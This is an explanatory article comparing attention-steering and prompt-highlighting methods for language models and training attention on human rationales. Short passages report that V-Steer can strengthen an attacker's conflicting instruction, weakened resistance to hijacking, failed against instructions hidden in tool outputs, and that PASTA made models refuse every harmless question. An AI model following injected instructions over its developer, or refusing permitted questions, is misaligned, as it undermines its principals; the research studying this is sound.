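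On the two tasks they examined most closely, sadness and seeking power, relevance fell steeply as they raised SpotLight's target but only slightly as they raised InstABoost's multiplier. Their charts treat a multiplier of 3 as equal in strength to a target of 0.1, and 19 as equal to 0.9. This matching is arbitrary, so the curves don't show which method loses more relevance for the same gain in instruction-following. A target of 0.4 is also four times the one Venkateswaran and Contractor used. But the tuning for the main comparison required only that replies be reasonably fluent, so it could favour settings that made replies irrelevant.

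Kang and Kim measured the same harm using school maths problems, whose numerical answers a program can check without relying on a model's judgement. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to give each solution in JSON and highlighted only the formatting instruction.

| | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| PASTA, factor 0.01 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, factor 0.1 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
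| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 95.4 | 78.7 |

With a target of 0.3, SpotLight almost eliminated format errors but cut correct answers by more than half. With a target of 0.1, correct formats rose by 16 points and correct answers fell by 4. The last row is the fairest test of SpotLight, since its developers used that target. PASTA may have done unusually badly because Kang and Kim chose its heads with only 10 examples. They were also promoting their own method, and they didn't test InstABoost. Adding worked examples to the prompt gave 98.9 percent correct formats and 87.1 percent correct answers. Both methods gave fewer correct answers than that at every setting shown, and their best format score was only a fraction of a point higher.

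Too much emphasis can even make a model break the highlighted instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a list of forbidden topics and told them to refuse questions about these topics and answer others as usual. They highlighted the whole instruction. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question, including ones like "How to blow up on social media as an influencer?" With SpotLight at a target of 0.1, the models were about as willing to answer harmless questions as before, but they refused more of them as the target rose. To follow the instruction, a model also has to take the question into account, so that it can tell whether the topic is forbidden.

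## Is there a better place than the attention weights to apply a user's emphasis?

Overwriting attention weights can make a model ignore the question, and most programs that do it have to switch off fused attention. Developers have therefore tried applying a user's emphasis in the text of the prompt, in the probabilities of the next token, and in the keys or values from which attention heads compute their output.

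### Asterisks and capital letters

The simplest option is to type the emphasis into the prompt, but this worked badly with the old models on which Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA. Putting asterisks around the instruction cut the share of LLaMA-7B's replies that were valid JSON from 60.0 to 18.6 percent, and quotation marks cut it to 4.6 percent. But putting asterisks around the sentence that stated a person's occupation raised accuracy slightly, from 87.4 to 90.6 percent.

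Newer models handle asterisks better. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* repeated most of PASTA's tests and found that asterisks never lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion version preferred a new fact to the old one 56.2 percent of the time with asterisks around the new fact, compared with 39.0 percent without them. Gemma 3 4B was less responsive, and its score for changing pronouns fell from 41.3 to 38.9 when asterisks were added.

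Capital letters also attract attention. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) changed only the case of the letters in benchmark questions. With the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case, Qwen2.5 7B gave the answer about 2 percentage points more of its attention and was right 1.85 points more often. Alternating capitals, as in "cOrReCt", attracted even more attention, up to 2.8 points, but lowered accuracy by as much as 2.9 points, and by up to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The odd capitalization probably makes the word harder for the model to read, so the extra attention brings in less useful information.

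These gains are the best that capitals could achieve, because the researchers capitalised the passage that the benchmark lists as the correct answer, which someone asking a real question can't do. The effect also nearly disappeared in the two text models that reason at length before answering, where accuracy typically changed by less than half a point.

### Comparing two sets of output scores

Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, leave the model's internal calculations alone. Their method, SPA, runs the model twice for each new token, once on the full prompt and once after replacing the highlighted words with a meaningless placeholder. Each run gives every possible next token a logit, the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability. The difference between the two runs shows what the highlighted words contribute, and SPA exaggerates it:

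$$\text{new logit}=\omega\,f(\text{full prompt})+(1-\omega)\,f(\text{prompt with placeholder})$$

Setting ω to 1 changes nothing, and Tian and Zhang found that 1.25 generally worked well. Suppose the prompt asks a model to count uppercase vowels, and the user highlights "uppercase". The logits below are invented.

| Next token | Full prompt | With placeholder | New logit, ω = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
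| AEIOU | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.375 |
| aeiou | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.125 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the correct "AEIOU" rises from 0.45 to 0.56.

Tian and Zhang designed SPA for programming because they had found that models attend less and less to the prompt as the program they are writing gets longer. Some of this decline is automatic, since the attention weights have to add up to 1 and every new token takes a share. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, SPA raised the share that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved from 75.6 to 88.5 percent. Its average gain across the models they compared was 7.7 points, compared with 1.2 for PASTA. But they normally applied SPA only after a first attempt had failed the tests supplied with the task, so the gain includes the benefit of a second try. Without those tests, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points.

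### Stretching the keys

Li and colleagues propose SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), which changes the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model matches them with queries. Fused attention can then run as usual.

To find out how to change the keys, the SEKA researchers had GPT-4o write short sentences with questions. One sentence was "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." They recorded the key of the answer, "capital", when the sentence appeared alone, when it followed a question about what the manager allocates, and when it followed an unrelated question about a climate model. The question has to come first because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later text. In some heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, a relevant question shifted the keys in a consistent direction. SEKA edits keys only in heads where this shift is large.

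For each of these heads, let *H* be the table of keys from the sentences alone, with one row per token, and *H*<sup>+</sup> the table of keys after relevant questions. SEKA computes

$$\Omega^{+}=\frac{1}{n}H^{\top}H^{+}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions along which the two sets of keys vary together most. A matrix *P*<sup>+</sup> extracts the part of any key that lies along these directions. Another matrix, *P*<sup>−</sup>, does the same for the weakest directions in the keys recorded after unrelated questions. The new key of a highlighted token is

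$$k'=k+\frac{g^{+}P^{+}k+g^{-}P^{-}k}{2}$$

where *g*<sup>+</sup> and *g*<sup>−</sup> set the strength. In most of their settings *g*<sup>−</sup> was 0, so SEKA simply stretched the part of the key that lies along the learned directions and left the rest alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highlighted word's key is (2, 1) and the first entry lies along the learned direction. With *g*<sup>+</sup> = 1 and *g*<sup>−</sup> = 0, SEKA changes the key to (3, 1). Leaving out the division by √*d<sub>k</sub>*, the score for a query of (1, 1) rises from 3 to 4. But the score for a query of (−1, 2) falls from 0 to −1, so the token with that query would attend less to the highlighted word. InstABoost adds the same constant for every query, whereas SEKA's effect depends on the query and can be the opposite of what the user intended. For changing pronouns with Gemma 3 12B, the best setting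 Li and colleagues found was a negative *g*<sup>+</sup>, which shrinks the supposedly relevant part of the key.

### How the methods compare on Qwen3 and Gemma 3

The table shows five models' scores on two of PASTA's tasks, naming an occupation and changing pronouns, with the same parts of the prompt highlighted.

| Task and model | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SPA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
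| Occupation, Qwen3 4B | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 68.0 | 91.0 |
| Occupation, Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 37.0 | 88.7 |
| Occupation, Qwen3 14B | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 90.3 |
| Occupation, Gemma 3 4B | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| Occupation, Gemma 3 12B | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 46.9 | 93.0 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3 4B | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 80.3 | 95.2 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3 8B | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 72.6 | 98.6 |
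| Pronouns, Qwen3 14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 98.7 |
| Pronouns, Gemma 3 4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 76.1 | 81.5 |
| Pronouns, Gemma 3 12B | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 | 97.7 |

SEKA improved on the unsteered model in every row, but asterisks did slightly better than SEKA in three of the ten. PASTA scored below the unsteered model in three rows. Its largest drop was on pronouns with Gemma 3 12B, from 93.9 to 68.5. These are PASTA's best results from three ways of choosing heads. On pronouns with Qwen3 4B, its original head search scored only 47.2. SPA did worse than no steering in nine rows, so its success with programs doesn't carry over to these tasks.

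The gains were much larger when the prompt contradicted something the models had learned in training. Without steering, the models preferred the prompt's fact 38 to 55 percent of the time. With SEKA, they preferred it at least 98 percent of the time. The learned directions weren't always the main reason for the gain. In Qwen3 4B, stretching the keys along random directions in the same heads raised the figure from 45 to 95 percent, but in Gemma 3 12B the same method reached only 63 percent.

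The pronoun scores aren't comparable with those from the original PASTA experiments, because Li and colleagues replaced the measure. The old one counted how many pronouns had changed, so an empty reply, which contains no unchanged pronouns, got a perfect score. A reviewer pointed this out in PASTA's public peer review. The new measure multiplies the share of pronouns changed by the share of the original text's other words that the reply keeps, so an empty reply scores 0.

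SEKA can make text more repetitive. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, measured fluency by how varied the short word sequences in a reply are, and found that SEKA lowered Qwen3 4B's fluency from 4.64 to 3.68 on the occupation task. They suspected that SEKA's strongest directions include some that keys share whether or not the question is relevant. So their method subtracts the table for unrelated questions from Ω<sup>+</sup> before looking for directions, which cancels whatever the two have in common. This lowered fluency only to 4.13, and accuracy was 92.4 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for SEKA.

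Ge and colleagues also applied the procedure to values. Editing only the values raised accuracy from 79.8 percent without steering to 82.4 percent and did not reduce fluency. Editing keys and values together was no more accurate than editing keys alone, and it lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on new facts from 98.9 percent to 93.4. Both methods need separate tuning for each model and task, which a person highlighting an ordinary prompt would not have done.

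### Answers in the middle of a long prompt

Language models often find information at the start or end of a long prompt more easily than in the middle. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied its position. When they applied SEKA to roughly the 5th to the 25th passage, the models found answers in the middle more easily than those at the ends. Editing fewer attention heads made the results more even across positions without much loss at the start or end.

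Highlighting all 30 passages could make the problem slightly worse. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model, whether it highlighted the middle passages or all of them. In Ge and colleagues' version of the test, SEKA raised Qwen3 8B's average over seven positions from 46.7 to 50.3 percent, and their own method raised it to 52.7. The highlight covered about two-thirds of the passages, so it revealed much less than highlighting the answer would have, but it still helps only a user who knows roughly where to look.

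### Scaling the values

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces V-Steer, which changes what tokens pass on rather than how much attention they get. V-Steer is meant for conflicts between a system message, in which a developer sets rules for a chatbot, and a user's message. If the developer writes "answer in English" and the user writes "answer in French", the model should answer in English.

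V-Steer multiplies the value of each token *t* by a factor *m<sub>t</sub>*, so that the head's output becomes

$$o=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(m_t v_t)$$

The factor is 1 + γ<sub>+</sub> for the instruction to strengthen, 1 − γ<sub>−</sub> for the one to weaken, and 1 for everything else. With the default settings of 2.5 and 0.75, the first two factors are 3.5 and 0.25. The edited values don't pass through a softmax, so the other tokens' contributions don't have to shrink. Multiplying the attention weights instead requires rescaling them afterwards, which changes every token's weight. The table shows both edits for the invented head from the comparison of PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost, with a factor of 5 for the instruction. Each number is the multiplier on a token's original value.

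| | Opening marker | Instruction | Question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Weights × 5, rescaled | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Values × 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.40 |

Editing the values leaves the question's contribution at 0.10. This advantage is smaller than it looks because every number in the last row is 1.4 times the one above it. For a single head, the two edits produce vectors that differ only in length. The longer vector preserves what the head adds about the question, but later layers rescale the residual stream, so the question can still lose influence relative to the instruction.

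V-Steer chooses its heads from a single run over the prompt. It estimates how much each instruction adds, through each head, to the logit of the first token the model would write, ignoring later layers. It then edits the heads where the user's instruction adds more than the developer's. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 83.5 percent obedience to the developer. Editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6 percent, and editing only the heads V-Steer rejected gave 5.4 percent. Editing every head worked about as well as V-Steer's selection but made badly repetitive replies 14 times as common, though they were still only 0.29 percent of cases.

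The next table shows how often models obeyed the developer when the two simple instructions conflicted. In the middle column, the system message also contained the sentence "You must always follow this constraint."

| Model | No steering | Added sentence | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 11.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 10.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9 | 31.7 | 92.0 |

With more detailed instructions, V-Steer scored 70 to 84 percent. Steering the attention weights scored 58 to 79 percent across these tests. On a broader benchmark that includes chat histories and tool outputs, V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 11.4 to 38.3 percent and Qwen2.5 32B's from 42.8 to 63.8 percent. A method that retrains the models scored 46.5 and 65.2 percent, respectively. V-Steer did not help when the conflicting instruction was hidden in a tool's output, and Llama's score there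 stayed at 0.

Even when the developer's and the user's instructions agreed, V-Steer lowered Llama's average score from 55.6 to 53.6 percent and its resistance to hijacking attempts from 66.2 to 57.6. A cruder version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, so nobody has to locate the instructions. It was almost as effective in most of the conflict tests, but it also weakens the user's question, and Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1 to 57.6 percent. Reducing γ<sub>−</sub> to 0.25 limited that loss to about 2 points but lowered obedience in one test from 82.9 to 60.6 percent.

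The method works just as well at strengthening the wrong instruction. Zeng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two conflicting demands in one message and attributed one to someone with more authority, such as a CEO rather than an intern. Strengthening the other demand reduced the model's obedience to the higher authority from 42.1 to 14.9 percent.

### Steering vectors that pull attention away

Controls that aren't meant to redirect attention can do so anyway. TalkTuner, for example, changes a chatbot's picture of its user by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a variant that adds a vector *r* to the queries to make a model behave in a certain way, such as seeking power. With strength λ, this changes the score of token *j* by

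$$\frac{\lambda\,r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax would cancel this number out if it were the same for every token, but in practice it varies with the key, so the vector moves attention between tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80 percent of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention away from them. One steered model's output for a maths problem included "the cost of the pizza is not provided", although the price was in the problem.

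Their method, SKOP, compares the keys of tokens that get much attention on ordinary tasks with the keys of tokens that get little. It finds the main directions in which they differ and removes those directions from *r*, but only in the 20% of heads most at risk. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored power-seeking from 1 to 4. In the retrieval test, the model had to find a fact in a 16,000-token prompt while a steering vector made it put its reply in quotation marks.

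| | Power-seeking | Maths problems (%) | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 75.2 | 97.8 |
| Vector added to queries | 2.55 | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 66.6 | 88.2 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the intended effect and prevented most of the damage. Preventing almost all movement of attention made steering largely ineffective, so these vectors work partly by moving attention. A steering vector could also weaken a user's highlight, since both act on the same attention scores, but Luo and colleagues did not test the two together.

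### Running costs

Li and colleagues measured computational overhead on Qwen3 8B with prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. The adaptive version of SEKA mixes four sets of directions, learned from different datasets, to suit each prompt.

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Memory for ten prompts at once (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 |
| Adaptive SEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 |
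| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 |
| SPA | 5.87 | one prompt at a time only |

SEKA adds 0.03 seconds to each prompt, and PASTA adds 1.03. Choosing heads takes one or two minutes for SEKA and about two hours for PASTA's original search. Tian and Zhang reported that SPA increased running time by only 27 percent, but their program used SPA only after a first attempt failed, and their prompts were short programming tasks.

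V-Steer edits the stored values once, before the model starts its reply. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 10.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.3 without steering and 24.7 for steering the attention weights. Steering the attention weights was slower mostly because it didn't use fused attention. In principle, a fixed boost like InstABoost's could use it, because adding a constant to a token's score is equivalent to giving every query and key one extra entry, which fused attention could process like the others. This would be harder for SpotLight, which has to measure how much attention the highlighted span already has.

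### When a plain instruction already works

If a model already follows a plain instruction, steering helps little and can do harm. Qwen3 8B scored 98.0 on pronouns without any emphasis, and none of the methods in the table raised that score by more than a point. Li and colleagues left out the JSON task, one of PASTA's biggest successes, because modern models do it almost perfectly. Rewording the instruction or adding asterisks is easy and works with closed models, so it makes sense to try that first.

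The case for steering is stronger when the highlighted text competes with something else, such as what the model learned in training, a conflicting instruction, or thousands of words of other material. In Qwen3 8B, asterisks raised the preference for new facts by 17 points, and SEKA raised it by 60. But that test only compares the probabilities of two next words, so it doesn't show that the model would write a good answer. Li and colleagues also used versions of Qwen3 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, whereas most people use versions that have. V-Steer's tests used instruction-trained models, and the added sentence helped little in them, but those models date from 2024.

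In all these comparisons, the benchmark, not a live user, determined what to highlight: the sentence with the answer, the exact wording of an instruction, or a fixed block of passages. A user might mark too much, too little or the wrong sentence. The choice can matter a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the developer 34.2 percent of the time when a program used attention patterns to guess where the two conflicting instructions were, compared with 83.5 percent when V-Steer was given their exact location.

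Even well-informed people may not mark what helps a model most. Tian and Zhang used an existing dataset in which programmers had marked the words a model should attend to in each task description. Emphasising those words raised the HumanEval solve rate by 3.7 percentage points, while emphasising the whole description raised it by 5.5. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different parts of the description at each step, so a narrow, fixed highlight can distract it.

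## Can a model be trained to attend where people say it should?

A highlight affects only one prompt, so someone has to mark the next one too. Training can make the change last. Annotators mark the words that justify each example's label, and developers train the model to attend to such words. The model then handles new texts without marks. Most of the experiments use classifiers rather than models that write text, because a label gives annotators something definite to justify.

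### From marks to a penalty

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. To supervise attention, developers add a second term that grows with the difference between the model's attention and the annotators' marks.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, did this with BERT. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data, e-SNLI, contains about 550,000 such pairs. For each pair, annotators highlighted the important words and wrote a short explanation, such as "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." Stacey and colleagues gave every token a number *e<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the token is marked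 and 0 otherwise, and turned these numbers into a target that adds up to 1:

$$d_i=\frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}$$

The loss is then

$$\text{Loss}=\text{Loss}_{\text{NLI}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{hi}-d_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the label. In the second, *a<sub>hi</sub>* is the attention weight from BERT's special classification token to token *i* in head *h*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *H* is the number of supervised heads, all in the last layer. The best λ for BERT was 1.

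Suppose the whole text is "The dog sleeps in bed", annotators have marked "dog" and "sleeps", and training supervises one head. The weights below are invented.

| | The | dog | sleeps | in | bed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| After training | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
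| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Only "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Before training, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.44. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.7, the first term is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and the total loss is 0.80. Moving the attention onto the marked words reduces the total to 0.38, even if the prediction doesn't change.

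The last row shows a weakness of the target. A head that attends only to "dog" gets a larger penalty than one that spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, even though "dog" is a marked word. The target treats all marked words as equally important, but annotators never said they were.

Some developers build the marks into the model instead of adding a penalty. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a classifier of moral language with a component that learns to predict which words people would mark. The classifier mixes these predictions with its own attention, in proportions that it learns during training.

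### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar texts

Models trained on natural language inference often learn shortcuts, such as guessing the label from the second sentence alone. Stacey and colleagues hoped human marks would steer BERT away from these shortcuts, so they also tested it on data it had not trained on. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 25 training runs.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | With the penalty |
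|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| Pairs that defeat a model reading only the second sentence | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, a collection from other sources | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| HANS, pairs that defeat shortcuts based on syntax | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI, pairs that people wrote to be difficult | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small but statistically significant, except on ANLI, which has three possible labels and where both models did no better than chance. A control experiment shows that the position of the marks matters. When the researchers shuffled the target among the words of each sentence, accuracy on the first test set fell to 89.50 percent, below that of ordinary BERT.

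Supervising three of the last layer's 12 heads worked better than supervising all of them, presumably because the other heads serve different functions. With all 12 supervised, the share of attention on the first sentence rose from 23 to 51 percent, which is consistent with the improvement on pairs that can't be solved from the second sentence alone. A stronger model, DeBERTa, gained much less, rising from 92.59 to 92.69 percent on the first test set.

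Other researchers have also found more benefit on unfamiliar data, but not reliably. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) aligned models with human rationales on two tasks. This made little difference on texts like those in training, but sometimes gave large gains on others. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tried an attention penalty on four small models and 14 versions of classification tasks. It raised the average score in 6 of the 14 for BERT, 8 for its successor ModernBERT, 7 for Pythia and 6 for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56, about what chance would produce if the penalty did nothing. The one striking success was in recognising arguments about topics absent from training, where BERT's score rose by 14 percent, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics. None of the other three models improved on the unfamiliar topics.

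### Turning marks into useful attention

The results may be mixed partly because the words people mark are not quite the words a model should attend to. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested this with hotel reviews in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*. The task was to predict whether a guest had rated the location, cleanliness or service well, with only 200 labelled and marked training reviews for each.

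They first trained a recurrent network on a large labelled set of hotel reviews and used its attention as the standard for comparison. The human marks matched it poorly, with an average distance between 0.52 and 0.59 on a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means no overlap. Annotators marked whole phrases, such as "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", while useful attention falls mainly on a few words like "cleanest" and "bathroom".

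Normally, nobody has the large labelled set. Bao and colleagues therefore learned how to convert marks into attention from a different subject, beer reviews, of which they had tens of thousands. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train classifiers on the beer reviews, which gives useful attention weights for every review.
2. Have another program pick out rationales in the same reviews, because marking them all by hand would cost too much.
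3. Train a network to predict the attention weights from the text and the rationales. An extra training term makes its internal vectors for beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that what it learns carries over.
4. Feed it the 200 hotel reviews with their human marks, and use the attention it predicts as the target for the hotel classifier.

The next table shows accuracy in percent. All the classifiers in it started from what the network had learned about language from both kinds of review.

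| Training on 200 hotel reviews | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 |
| Labels, with the marks as the target | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 |
| Labels, with converted marks as the target | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 |
| Labels, with attention from the large labelled set as the target | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 |

Using the marks directly raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points and made the predictions about service worse. Converting the marks first raised average accuracy by 3.5 points. The converted marks were also much closer to the model answer, at a distance of 0.24 to 0.31.

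A classifier trained without marks needed 800 labelled reviews for location, 1,900 for service and 3,100 for cleanliness to match the one trained with converted marks. Bao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that marking roughly doubles the cost of labelling, so 200 marked reviews would cost about as much as 400 unmarked ones. Marking therefore appears much cheaper, though the comparison leaves out the cost of the beer reviews.

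### Explanations that people prefer

Developers also supervise attention to get better explanations. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative by weighting each sentence. One learned its weights from the labels alone. The other also learned from 1,800 reviews in which people had marked their reasons, and it weighted each sentence by the probability that a person would mark it. The second network classified 90 percent of the 200 test reviews correctly, against 88.5 percent for the first, a difference of three reviews.

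The researchers then took the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly and highlighted each network's top three sentences. Online workers saw both versions and chose the one that better supported the classification. They preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43 percent of the reviews and the unsupervised network's for 20 percent, and judged the two equal for 36 percent. The unsupervised network tended to pick out plot details, while the supervised one chose opinions, such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking."

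The workers judged only whether the sentences supported the label, so this tests how plausible the explanations are. Strout and colleagues noticed a possible drawback. In reviews that both networks misclassified, the supervised network's sentences supported the wrong label, while the other network's more often supported the right one. There were too few such reviews to be sure, but a reader who wants to catch mistakes might be better off with the other network's less convincing highlights.

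### Does the penalty change what the model relies on?

Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to put little attention on certain words while still using them, which shows that attention can change while the predictions stay the same. A penalty that pulls attention towards marked words could have an equally superficial effect. The penalty depends only on the attention weights, so a model can satisfy it with the supervised heads and base its decision on information from other heads.

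This is a real possibility with Supervised Rational Attention, because the method supervises just one of BERT's 144 heads. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) tested it. The English data consists of 20,148 social media posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech, and annotators marked the words that led them to label a post offensive or hate speech. The penalty is again a squared difference, and it applies only to posts with marks.

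Eilertsen and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting words after training. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops without the most-attended words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops with only those words, so lower is better. Overlap measures agreement with the human marks, counting a highlight as correct if it overlaps with them by more than half. The first two rows come from an earlier study, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison.

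| | Classification (F1) | Overlap | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without supervision | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with an older attention penalty | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Supervision quadrupled the overlap between the model's highlighted words and the words people marked, but deleting the highlighted words affected the supervised model slightly less than it affected ordinary BERT. Sufficiency improved, which means the highlighted words are enough for the model to reach its decision. These results suggest that the model can use the highlighted words but can also reach its decision without them. Part of the gain in overlap depends on the cut-off for highlighting a word. On a measure that considers all possible cut-offs, supervised attention scored 0.753 and ordinary BERT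 0.778.

The gap between plausibility and faithfulness was wider on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, where supervised attention had an overlap of 0.716 with the human marks and a comprehensiveness of 0.454. On the same type of model, LIME, which perturbs the text and measures how the output changes, had a lower overlap (0.586) but twice the comprehensiveness (0.909). If LIME highlighted more words, that would explain some of the difference. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as both more faithful and closer to human judgement. The overlap supports the claim about human judgement, but the deletion tests give only mixed support for the claim about faithfulness.

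They also checked whether the model treats posts about groups such as women or immigrants fairly, using three scores for which closer to 1 is better. In the table, "toxic" covers both offensive posts and hate speech.

| What the model has to tell apart | BERT | Supervised Rational Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and normal posts that both mention a group | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| Normal posts that mention a group and toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.718 |
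| Toxic posts that mention a group and normal posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.835 |

The supervised model was better at recognising attacks on a group but worse at separating them from harmless mentions of it. The marks seem to have had little effect on either result. With the penalty switched off, the researchers' own model scored 0.717, 0.717 and 0.817, and the strongest penalty they tried changed each score by less than 0.004.

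Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, got a more encouraging result with a recurrent network, but on only one of two collections of text. For the first collection, the task was to decide whether one thing in a sentence helps or harms another, as in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", and for the second, to identify one party's attitude towards another. After training the network, they masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected its confidence. They then counted how many words a person would have to check to reach that word, starting with the most attended.

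In the first collection, the penalty raised accuracy from 80.4 to 88.7 percent. For correct predictions, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0, so attention had become a much better guide to what the network relied on. In the second collection, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.7 percent, but a person would still have had to check 17 words, more than if they had checked in random order. Yet crowd workers who compared the attention displays for this collection preferred the supervised version 35 percent of the time and the original 18 percent, with the rest draws. The higher accuracy shows that training had changed the network's decisions, but its attention still didn't show what those decisions depended on.

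*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examines the same problem in transformers and reports how well several measures of word importance agreed with human marks on short film reviews, on a scale up to 100. An attention penalty raised the agreement of attention itself from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement for a gradient-based measure barely changed, from 50.7 to 50.6, while agreement for a method that traces contributions through the layers rose from 59.0 to 64.5. If the model had switched to the marked words, these other measures should have moved much further. Penalising the gradient-based measure directly raised its agreement only to 53.8, so attention seems to be unusually easy to change without changing much else.

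Training can make attention more plausible without using human marks on the particular text or any information about the model. Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways to make attention in recurrent networks more plausible, including training it to match a target generated by a simple rule. For restaurant reviews, the rule picks out nouns, verbs and adjectives and weights each word by how often annotators mark it in general. In some of their networks, training on this target produced attention that matched human marks better than training on the marks themselves did. They also found that adding recurrent layers made attention less plausible with every method, probably because the layers mix information until the words are hard to tell apart. They did not test faithfulness.

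Results are better for some image classifiers. *CAMAL* (2026) reports that supervising attention with outlines of the relevant regions made it more faithful, as measured by removing and inserting the most-attended pixels. The change is therefore not always superficial, but it can be, so developers have to run a deletion test to check.

Deletion tests have weaknesses too. *Learning to Explain* (2026) points out that deleting words produces unnatural text, and that a model may compensate by using other words. It argues for judging explanations by their agreement with human rationales instead, and trains a separate network to predict those rationales from a model's attention patterns. But this network learns what people would find convincing. It could highlight "awful" in a film review because people always mark that word, even if the classifier relied on the director's name.

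### How good are the marks?

Learning to rely on the marked words helps a model only if those words contain what the task requires. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the same two deletion tests to human marks in six collections of text and found two common faults. Annotators may leave out something necessary. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, one annotator did not mark the album's title, and the marked words alone gave the model almost no support for the right answer. Annotators may also stop too early. In a comment with two insults, one annotator marked only the first, so deleting the marked words changed nothing.

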